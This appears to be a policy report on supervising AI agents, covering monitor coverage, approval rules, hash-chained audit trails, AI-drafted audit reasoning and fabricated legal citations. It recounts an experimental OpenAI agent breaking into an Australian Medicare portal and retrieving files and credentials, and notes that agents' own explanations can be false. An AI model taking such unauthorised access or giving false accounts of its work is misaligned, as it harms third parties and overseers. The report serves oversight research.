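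The monitors check every transcript, but people review very few of them. That may be a sensible use of people's time, but the 50 cases can't show how much harm the monitors miss, because people see only the cases the monitors ranked as most urgent. To estimate that, Anthropic would also need people to review a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. The low block rate is hard to interpret too, since it could result from well-behaved agents or from a monitor that blocks too little.

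OpenAI reports how often people intervened in tasks, grouped by how long a person would take to do them. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. An AI classifier judged success, and tasks with uncertain outcomes were excluded. OpenAI describes its measurement efforts as preliminary.

Counting interventions only in successful tasks can mislead. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, complete 40 unaided, complete 45 after a supervisor corrects them, and fail at 15. Supervisors intervened in 45 of the 85 successes, or 53%. If supervisors become careless and correct only 10 of those 45 tasks, the other 35 will fail, and the share of successes with an intervention will drop to 10 of 50, or 20%. The agents would appear to need much less help although they hadn't improved. A reader could notice the problem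 because the success rate would also fall, provided that the classifier recognised the extra failures.

An intervention rate also doesn't show whether the supervisor understood the work. A supervisor can intervene just by supplying a missing password or telling the agent to try again, and one who reads every line and agrees with it may never intervene. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. The fall in interventions may be entirely due to better agents needing less correction, but neither figure measures what the staff knew about the work they accepted.

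An organisation could test supervisors' understanding directly by taking a small random sample of sessions and asking the supervisor, soon after each one, what the agent changed, why it chose that approach and what could go wrong. An independent expert could then compare the answers with the work. This resembles the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

All these figures are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds that public information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Staff opinions don't solve this problem. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

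METR later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It reported in November that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This broadly agrees with Anthropic's own account, but METR was studying the pace of progress and did not test how well people supervise the agents. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

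That reason applies to details of how Anthropic trains its models, but much less to the share of planted harmful actions that supervisors or monitors catch. A company could publish that share without revealing how the monitors work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. Those evaluators would be well placed to measure the share.

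### Should people approve each action?

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The usual alternative is to give each agent narrow permissions, check its actions automatically and have people review a sample afterwards. Others argue that an agent should never take a consequential action unless a person has approved it first.

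The test with dangerous commands gives the first side a strong argument. The automatic check allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If the testers had spotted these 116 as well as they spotted the rest, they would have refused about 17.

The benefit of adding a person looks even smaller when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous. At the rates in the test, people would have to answer about 1.75 million prompts to stop one dangerous command that the automatic check had missed. At 30 seconds each, that would take nearly 15,000 hours.

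But this is only an argument against requiring approval for every action, so someone who wants prior consent for consequential actions can accept it. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. If the same were true of the supervisor's 120 requests an hour, she would receive about one irreversible request an hour and could spend ten minutes on it. The share would be much higher at an insurer whose agents mostly pay claims, because nearly half of the actions in the study were software engineering.

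Sending approvers fewer requests might not be enough, because even early in a session the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Approvers also need to see the evidence behind a request and know what will happen if they agree.

Supporters of prior consent also argue that sampled review comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. They add that a customer whose agent is about to move her savings is entitled to decide whether it should, even if she would rarely recognise a bad transfer. The other side can reply that she may consent in advance by setting limits, which Mills expects to become more common. That seems reasonable for moving £50 between her own accounts, but it is harder to defend for cashing in a pension under a permission she gave two years earlier.

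In practice the two sides overlap. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The two sides disagree mainly about which actions are consequential enough to stop for human approval, and whether the person approving them adds anything.

Anyone who proposes replacing individual approvals with permissions and checks needs to measure how many harmful actions these stop before they take effect, and how many harmless ones they block. They also need to estimate how many harmful actions get through. If reviewers find nothing harmful in a random sample of 1,000 permitted actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For an organisation whose agents take a million actions a month, that could mean up to about 3,000 harmful ones. The sample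 should therefore be larger where the possible harm is serious. The organisation should also record how long it takes to discover each harmful action and how much of the damage it can reverse.

Permissions also need to be tested as a whole. An agent that can make payments of up to £500 each without approval can still lose £50,000 through 100 wrong payments, so it also needs a limit on its total spending.

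Those who want agents to get approval before acting need to measure how often the actual approvers catch unsound actions, at their normal workload and on the kinds of action that require approval. They should also count the sound actions that approvers refuse and measure the harm caused by delay, which may be trivial for a software update but serious for a claimant waiting for money. They also need to sample the actions that went ahead without approval, to estimate how many consequential ones the rules had classed as routine.

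An organisation that already uses approvals could collect much of this evidence without removing them. It could run an automatic check in the background, record what the check would have blocked, and plant harmless test requests that look dangerous. If approvers catch many of the planted requests that the check misses, their approval is worth keeping for that kind of action. If they catch almost none, the organisation should either give them better information and more time, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

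## Audit trails: what a record of events can prove

When an approver lets a harmful action through, the organisation has to work out what happened. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what did what, kept so that people can reconstruct events. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model answered her, which instructions and settings were active, who approved the release, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, these details are spread across separate software logs, configuration files and email threads.

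A useful trail contains three kinds of record. An event log shows what happened and when. A provenance record shows which model version, data and instructions produced an output. A decision record shows what the reviewer saw, what she did and what else she could have done.

Suppose an accounts agent reads a supplier's invoice for £4,180 as £4,810. A reviewer approves the payment, and the firm overpays by £630.

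| Record | Fields | What they show about this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | Time and time zone; the agent, person or system that acted; the action and its result; invoice number, payee and amount; permission used | The agent opened the invoice at 10:02 and proposed £4,810 at 10:03. The reviewer approved it at 10:14, and the payment left at 10:15. |
| Provenance record | Model version and settings; version of the standing instructions; the user's request; copies of the invoice and purchase order as the agent received them; tools used; original output | The agent worked from a blurred scan, using a model version that the firm had installed the day before. |
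| Decision record | Reviewer's name and role; what her screen displayed; documents she could open and those she did open; options available; action taken, with any change or written reason | Her screen displayed the agent's summary. She could approve or reject the payment but couldn't open the invoice. |

If the firm had only the event log, it would probably blame the reviewer, who had eleven minutes to check the invoice and approved a wrong amount. The decision record suggests that the design of her screen was at fault instead. The provenance record lets the firm find every other invoice the new model version has read.

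Provenance is often the hardest of these to collect, because the firm may rent its model from a supplier that keeps its own records or changes the model without renaming it. Ojewale and colleagues accept that no single organisation controls the whole life of a language model, and want audit trails that still work with partial information from each company involved.

### Making alterations detectable

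Someone who has made a serious mistake may be tempted to edit the record. Cryptographic hashes make such edits detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct other data with the same hash.

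To link the entries in a log, the software includes each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here are the four events from the invoice payment, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agent opens invoice | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 10:03, agent proposes £4,810 | a41f | 7c09 |
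| 3 | 10:14, reviewer approves | 7c09 | e3b2 |
| 4 | 10:15, system sends payment | e3b2 | 58d6 |

Suppose an employee later changes the amount in entry 2 to £4,180, so that the agent appears to have read the invoice correctly.

1. An auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets 19ce, which doesn't match the recorded 7c09.
2. The employee could replace 7c09 with 19ce, but entry 3 still contains the old hash.
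3. Correcting entry 3 changes its own hash, so he also has to correct entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.
4. If he controls the whole log, he can do all of this with a short program. The firm therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside his control, such as an external auditor. If the auditor already holds 58d6, the rewritten log will end in a different hash and expose the change.

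If a firm sends out a hash of its log once a day, someone could rewrite up to a day's entries before the next hash. A mismatch shows only that something changed, so the firm also needs a separate copy of the log to recover the original.

Hashing preserves false entries as well as true ones. If the software writes "reviewer checked purchase order" whenever the approval page loads, the chain will keep that statement even when nobody checked the order. Hashing also can't reveal events that were never logged. Deleting entry 3 would break the chain, but if the logging software had crashed between 10:05 and 10:20, the next entry would link to entry 2 without a break. If a clerk photographs the invoice and asks a chatbot about it on her own phone, nothing appears in the firm's log. To find these problems, the firm has to compare the log with records it doesn't produce itself, such as bank statements.

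### Giving agents their own identities

An agent often works through the account of the person who started it. Suppose an accounts clerk makes 40 payments in a morning and an agent makes another 260 through her login. An event log that identifies only the login can't show which payments were hers. She may then have to answer for payments she never saw, or she may blame the agent for one she made.

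An agent with its own identity has its own credentials, and each log entry records the agent, the run, the person or team it was acting for, and the permission it used. Recording the run distinguishes between copies of the same agent, since one clerk may have several working at once. Separate credentials also let the firm give the agent fewer permissions than the clerk has, and withdraw those permissions without locking the clerk out. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, cite work on delegation that treats an agent's authority as limited, auditable and revocable, so that a user's broad request doesn't authorise every later step.

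The agent's identity helps establish which person or organisation has to answer for the payment, though it doesn't make the agent itself accountable. This works only in systems that check identities, so an agent that gets into another organisation's server through a public web page may leave no name there.

### Sequence, cause and reasons

The invoice error happened a day after the firm installed a new model version, but that doesn't show that the new version caused it. The blurred scan alone may have caused it. To find out, the firm could give the blurred scan to the old version and a clear scan to the new one, repeating each test several times because a language model's answers can vary. It can run these tests only if the provenance record preserved the scan, the instructions and the settings, and if the old version is still available.

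Many agents also write an explanation of what they did, but this is another output of the model and may not reflect how the model decided what to do. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also produce the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence used to justify the action. If the agent wrote "amount matches the purchase order" and the event log contains no sign that it opened the purchase order, the explanation is false. If the log shows that it opened the order, the explanation might be true, but the agent could also have ignored the amount.

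Public documents about AI agents also describe records more often than the controls that would use them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, technical documents and governance sources about AI agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them. Only 6 made clear where someone or something could stop the agent, 4 whether an independent check validated its work, 2 how to recover from a wrong action, and 1 how an affected person could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail and point out that companies may have controls they don't describe publicly. The figures therefore don't measure how common such controls are, but a customer comparing products through public documents would learn much more about logging than about remedies.

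Logs also detect nothing unless a person or a program examines them, and that can happen long after the event.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's account. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent had difficulty finding the answer and gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of the government agency Services Australia. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

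Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. All times in the table are Australian.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's internal record of the incident | 19 June, about 4–5am | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | By 12 August | 10 September, 2:42am | At least 29 days |
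| Email to Services Australia noticing it | 10 September, 2:42am | 11 September, 2:12pm | 35.5 hours |
| Noticing the email to confirming the vulnerability | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |

Most reports give the US date for the access, 18 June, and the Australian date for the email, 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between them, but the gap was 83 days in a single time zone. The extra day hardly matters here, though a similar mismatch between two logs could make an approval appear to come after the payment it authorised.

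OpenAI's records let its staff reconstruct, weeks later, the agent's task, how it got in and much of what it did there. The first reconstruction seems to have been incomplete. The September email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but according to IT-Online, the company's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. How much reassurance a finding of no evidence gives depends on how thorough the search was.

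Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, mainly explained the second interval when he gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Better logs would not have removed this delay, because by then OpenAI already knew about the access.

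There is less reported evidence about the first interval, but the most likely explanation is that nobody was examining these records closely enough as they came in. OpenAI found the incident only after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, prompted a review of earlier activity. By then there were billions of training and evaluation runs to search. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, later said the review covered 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

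Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unintended ways. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare access and alerted staff. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it made the claim. Testing the monitor on new incidents that its builders don't know about would provide better evidence.

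Services Australia didn't detect the access either. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Several things remain unclear:

- Whether OpenAI had any monitor on these runs in June, and whether it raised an alert that nobody followed up.
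- Whether Services Australia's own logs recorded the agent's commands, or recorded them in a form that looked like ordinary traffic.
- Why OpenAI's first account of the credentials differed from its later one.
- How many similar incidents the AI-assisted review has missed.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government systems. This is some evidence that there were none, but its strength depends on how likely the review was to catch one. Anthropic could estimate this by hiding a few invented break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the review finds.

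### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to a system, and monitor how it operates.

Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

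An agent that only pays supplier invoices probably wouldn't be high-risk, so the owner would have to choose a standard. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The log must identify the reviewer but needn't record what she saw. Article 12 doesn't mention linked hashes. The Act also requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but it sets no deadline for examining a log entry.

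Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. OpenAI's review of its agents' activity goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A company that deleted its logs after six months and began a similar review on 6 October 2026 would have no logs from before April.

### Testing whether a trail works

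An organisation can test its audit trail for completeness, the share of real actions that have a full record, before it needs to rely on the trail. If a firm's bank statement contains 2,000 payments and 1,940 of them have all three kinds of record, completeness is 97%. The firm should examine the other 60 individually, because 60 payments by the same person would be more worrying than a random software fault. It should also look for logged payments that don't appear on the statement. For actions that leave no outside record, such as reading a file, the firm can have a test agent carry out a known list of actions, then count how many appear in the log.

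High completeness doesn't show that anyone can make sense of the records. The best test of that is to reconstruct randomly chosen decisions:

1. Draw the decisions from an outside source, such as the bank statement. If the tester draws them from the trail, she can never pick one that is missing from it.
2. Give the trail to someone who took no part in those decisions, and set a time limit.
3. Ask her which model version and documents the agent used, what the reviewer's screen displayed, who had authority to approve the payment, and what happened in what order.
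4. Check her answers against evidence from outside the trail. For a few test payments, the firm can record the reviewer's screen, with her knowledge, so that it already knows the right answers.

If a reviewer correctly reconstructs 27 of 30 sampled decisions, the success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. The reviewer doesn't have to make the model produce the same output again. The sample should include decisions from near the end of the retention period, since old links and file formats may have stopped working.

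The time from an event to its detection indicates whether anyone reads the trail. An organisation should report it separately from the time between detection and telling those affected, because the two delays need different remedies. In the Medicare case, faster monitoring would have shortened the time to detection, and a rule about giving notice with partial information would have shortened the time to notification. Kwon said OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement, though it is unclear whether the 48 hours began with the hack or with its discovery.

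Like detection rates from defect tracing, detection times look too good at first. Suppose ten incidents happen in January, and staff find six after two days and the other four after 200 days. A report written in February would give an average of two days, but the final average would be about 81. The organisation should group incidents by the month they happened and update the figures as it finds more incidents. Planted incidents also help, since the tester knows when each one began and can count those that nobody finds.

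### Surveillance, privacy and storage

A decision record shows which documents a reviewer opened and for how long, and a manager could use it to rank reviewers. This is a serious objection to keeping such records because the same fields could reveal a careless review. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how people work, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance.

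An employer can reduce the problem by recording only actions on the items under review, not keystrokes or webcam images. It can report results by team, open individual records only for an incident or a random test, and log every manager who looks at them. The record can also protect staff. The reviewer who approved the £4,810 payment would need it to show that her screen never displayed the invoice. But she has reason to trust these limits only if someone other than her manager enforces them.

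Provenance records can create a privacy problem, since an insurer's may contain copies of claimants' medical reports. If the reports themselves are in a hash chain, deleting one breaks the chain. The insurer can instead store each report elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain, which will still verify after the report is deleted. An outsider could still recover short data, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possible value and comparing the results with the stored hash. The insurer therefore has to add a secret random value before hashing, and delete that value along with the data. Once the data is deleted, nobody can fully reconstruct the decision, so the insurer should take the time limits for appeals and legal claims into account when setting the deletion date.

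The cost of storage is rarely a good reason to keep no trail. If each of the insurer's 20,000 monthly claims produces five megabytes of records, the insurer will have about 8.4 terabytes after seven years, which would cost about $170 a month to store at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month. Examining records costs much more. At the same price, OpenAI's 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month to store, but the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day, or over $15 million a month, to review them. Checking new entries as they arrive also costs money, but it can reveal an incident in time to limit the damage.

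## Documenting professional judgement when AI can write the reasons

An audit trail can show that a reviewer opened an invoice and approved the payment, but not why she thought the payment was right. Organisations mostly rely on people's written reasons for that.

Written reasons matter most for professional judgement, which is the reasoned choice a qualified person makes when the rules do not settle the answer. For example, accounting rules require a company to allow for customers who may not pay, but no rule settles whether £300,000 is a sensible allowance for one struggling customer.

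### What written reasons are for

Auditors have unusually detailed rules about recording their judgements. The main one is ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, which Ireland's accounting regulator, IAASA, publishes as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023). Auditors must record enough for an experienced auditor who knows the client's industry, but has no previous connection to the audit, to understand the work done, the evidence obtained, and the significant judgements that led to the conclusions.

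Suppose a retailer still owes a wholesaler £900,000, and the wholesaler sets aside £300,000 in case it never receives the full amount. Two auditors accept the allowance and record their reasons:

- Auditor A: "We discussed the allowance with management, applied professional scepticism and concluded that it was reasonable."
- Auditor B: "The retailer owed £2.0m at year end and had paid £1.1m by 20 February (bank statement, ref. 14). Its bank renewed its loan on 3 February (letter, ref. 15), but its sales have fallen by 12% (accounts, ref. 16). We would have set aside £450,000. The £150,000 difference is too small to affect our opinion."

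Auditor A's note fails the test because a stranger can't tell what he considered. Auditor B's note appears useful because a stranger could disagree with it, perhaps by arguing that a 12% fall in sales calls for a larger allowance. She also mentions the evidence against her conclusion. ISA 230 requires auditors to record how they dealt with information that is inconsistent with their final conclusion on a significant matter.

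ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, explains in *Documenting significant professional judgements in an ISA UK audit* that the auditing standard requires auditors to document a judgement only when it is important for a proper understanding of the audit. They can discard notes of preliminary thinking. They should write the record promptly, since later records tend to be less accurate, and they can't rely on a spoken explanation alone.

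IAASA gives two reasons for recording significant judgements: to explain the auditor's conclusions and to reinforce the quality of the judgement. While writing down why £300,000 is enough, an auditor may notice that it is too little. If an AI system writes the note for her, she may lose that benefit even if the note is correct.

### The FRC's guidance on AI

The FRC has published two pieces of guidance on applying the existing standards to AI, without adding new requirements. Its *AI in audit* (2025) covers what a team should record when it uses AI to perform audit procedures. The audit file should briefly explain what the tool does, which version the team used, what data or prompts the team entered, why the tool was suitable and how the team used the output. The firm can keep other details, such as how it developed and tested the tool, in a central record.

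The guidance includes an invented example in which an AI tool flags accounting entries because their amounts are unusual for their description. The audit team finds that the amounts are correct. It then realises that the other entries with the same description may be the odd ones, checks them, and finds genuine transactions with the wrong description. The team records why it thinks none of the entries is fraudulent and why the mistake is confined to the ones it found. A team that stopped after confirming the flagged amounts could have written an equally confident note, but an experienced reader would see that the team had not explained why the tool flagged those entries.

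The FRC is more relaxed about AI tools that draft working papers. A team may not have to mention such a tool on the file if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report and the significant matters without knowing about it. The FRC reasonably wants to avoid excessive paperwork, which takes time away from the audit, but an inspector may then be unable to tell from the file whether a person or an AI tool wrote the reasons for a judgement.

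The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three categories.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool's output is wrong or incomplete | A summary shortens every part of a long document equally and loses a passage that matters to the audit |
| Misuse of output | The output is sound, but the auditor misreads or misapplies it | An auditor mistakes a summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of the whole contracts |
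| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's approved method falls short of auditing standards, even if the tool works and staff follow the method | A firm overestimates how well a tool finds risky contracts, and so how much assurance it gives |

The guidance also describes two hypothetical uses of AI in which people have different roles. In one, an AI tool summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor must read the full minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm requires this because it is unsure that current models can summarise reliably enough for a lighter review.

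In the other, a tool searches a company's contracts for signs, such as refund terms, that the company may have misstated its revenue, and gives each contract a risk score. The auditor tests every contract above a set score. Nobody checks the individual scores, but the auditor considers whether the results fit her understanding of the company. The firm relies mainly on how well the tool performed in testing before release.

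Both arrangements seem sensible, but the audit file would be weak evidence that the auditor had done their part. An auditor who read only the summary of the minutes could leave much the same file as one who also read the minutes. The firm could check whether auditors read the minutes by deleting an important item from a few test summaries and seeing whether the auditors' notes mention it. In the contract example, a risky contract with a low score would never reach the auditor. The FRC tells auditors to stay alert for signs of this while testing the high-scoring contracts, but testing a random sample of low-scoring ones would provide better evidence.

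The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that "the human auditor is always accountable". In *AI*, an article for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Jones and Highley (2026) list the records they think the FRC would expect in an investigation, including records of why the firm selected the tool, how it tested the tool, how the team reviewed the outputs and why the team considered them reliable. Firms should keep these records, but an AI tool could draft convincing versions of all of them.

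There is little public evidence on whether audit files are better or worse when AI helps to write them. The FRC says its 2026 guidance doesn't respond to any deficiencies it has identified. But DataSnipper, which sells software to auditors, reports that FRC inspections have not yet caught up with the use of AI on audit files, largely because they run a year behind. The FRC plans to review generative AI at the eight largest UK firms later in 2026.

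### What happens when reasons become cheap

The worry about AI-written reasons can be set out as an argument:

1. Written reasons are evidence that someone thought about a decision only if they are harder to produce without thinking about it.
2. Before language models, detailed and coherent reasons were hard to write without studying the case.
3. An AI system can now write such reasons in seconds, whether or not anyone has studied the case.
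4. So written reasons alone are now weaker evidence that anyone thought about the decision.

Suppose 90% of careful reviewers leave a detailed, coherent note. Before AI, perhaps 15% of careless reviewers did too. Careful reviewers were then six times as likely to leave such a note, so seeing one would raise a reader's confidence that the reviewer had been careful from 50% to about 86%. If AI lets 80% of careless reviewers leave such a note, seeing one would raise that confidence from 50% to only about 53%.

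AI mainly weakens the evidence provided by notes like Auditor B's, which used to require someone to read the bank statement. It makes less difference to boilerplate like Auditor A's, which was always weak evidence of thought. Even before AI, auditors could copy such a sentence from last year's file, and many presumably did.

Specific, checkable reasons keep their value whether a person or an AI writes them. Anyone with the file can check whether the retailer paid £1.1 million and whether its bank renewed the loan. If both facts are right, they support the allowance just as well when an AI tool found them.

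I think this reply successfully defends the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the auditor exercised any judgement. If she signed the note without reading it, the firm has only the AI tool's output, and nobody could have noticed its mistakes.

Even when reasons can be checked, someone has to check them. AI can quickly write a note with twelve references, but if each takes four minutes to look up, checking the note still takes 48 minutes. A busy reviewer may look up none of them and still find the long list reassuring.

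A note can also mislead even when every reference is accurate. If an auditor asks an AI tool to justify a £300,000 allowance, the tool may cite the renewed loan and leave out the falling sales. She can test for this by asking it to justify £100,000 and £600,000 from the same file. If all three notes are equally persuasive, their persuasiveness isn't evidence that any of the figures is right.

### Invented citations

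If nobody checks the specific reasons in a court filing, fabricated ones can reach the judge. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a judge expects the lawyer whose name is on the filing to have confirmed that those decisions exist. AI systems sometimes invent such decisions. In the first prominent US case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer who had used ChatGPT cited ten fabricated cases, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

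The leading English example comes from a legal challenge to the London Borough of Haringey. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reports that a law centre solicitor, assisted by a paralegal, instructed a barrister to act for the claimant. The claimant's written case cited five decisions that didn't exist. The solicitors called these "minor citation errors", according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). Mr Justice Ritchie disagreed, referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, although he could not establish that AI had caused the errors.

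In the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two judges then considered whether the barrister, and a lawyer in a separate case, should face proceedings for contempt of court, and decided against it. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the judges also said heads of barristers' chambers and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. In future cases, the court will ask whether those heads and partners have done so.

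In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, looking up the five false citations would have exposed them, whatever had produced them. The court could not tell from the names on the document that nobody had done this. Questioning revealed more, because, according to Mosby, the barrister could not explain to the court's satisfaction how the false citations had arisen.

Such cases have continued. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 1,545 on 4 June 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a company blog, gives 2,184 on 10 October, of which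 1,492 were in the United States. The database grew by about five decisions a day in both periods, though some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

These totals don't measure how often lawyers fail to check their citations. Charlotin, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains that the database tracks court decisions, not every fake citation. Nobody knows how many false citations lawyers removed before filing, or how many both lawyers and courts missed.

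Two US entries from 2026 in Charlotin's list show different problems. In *Gregoire v. Board of Trustees of SF BART*, according to Charlotin, a lawyer cited one fabricated case, and the court imposed a $1,000 penalty and further legal training. For *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, Charlotin lists one fabricated case, one fabricated exhibit or submission, and four sources that the filing misrepresented. Charlotin has built a tool that checks whether a case exists, but someone usually has to read a real document to find out whether it supports the claim.

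Output from specialist legal research tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering. Newer tools may do better, but the library also gives a 2026 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Farris*, as an example of the problem.

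UNC Law Library reports that one US state has changed its court rules so that filings must include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This may make lawyers more careful, because a false statement could have consequences, but a lawyer can still sign it without checking the citations. A link from each citation to the relevant paragraph of the decision would be better evidence, since the judge or the opposing lawyer could check it in a minute or two.

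### Recording a view first, and giving reasons for approvals

One remedy is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's. The FRC suggests that a review may involve forming an independent view and comparing the tool's output with it. For example, an auditor might list a company's main risks before opening the AI-generated list.

Recording a professional's own answer before they see the AI's makes the AI's influence measurable. Chanda and colleagues could tell how often CORA's answers helped or misled physicians only because the physicians had answered alone first. Reviewers can't work this out from a file that contains only the final answer.

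It is less clear whether recording a view first improves the final decision. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped physicians whether or not they formed a view first. A reviewer can also write a careless first view, or get one from another AI tool. The method is therefore more useful for measuring judgement than for ensuring that reviewers exercise it.

Recording a first view also takes time, so an organisation might do it for only a sample of cases. If the insurer's reviewers recorded a first view on 250 of the 5,000 claims they open each month, and each took four extra minutes, this would take about 17 of their 500 hours. Audit firms would have to decide to keep these first views, because ISA 230 lets auditors discard notes of preliminary thinking.

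Another remedy is to require reasons for approvals as well as rejections, so that approving is no longer the easier choice. But if each reason takes a minute to write, a reviewer who now checks 60 claims in six hours would check only about 51.

The insurer could instead pick one claim in ten at random and ask the reviewer for a reason, whatever she decides. That would take about six minutes a day. Asking which document she relied on and what would have changed her mind should produce answers that are easier to check than an empty box marked "reason" would. But she could still paste the questions into a chatbot, so the insurer would sometimes have to ask her in person.

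### Comprehension audits

A comprehension audit is a formal version of asking in person. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin and colleagues propose it for companies whose AI systems do much of their own research and development. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. The procedure works as follows:

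1. Auditors with expert knowledge, preferably from outside the company, choose a piece of work at random or because they suspect a problem. It may consist of hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.
2. The auditors study the code, experiments and records without telling the people responsible.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
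4. For up to about 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
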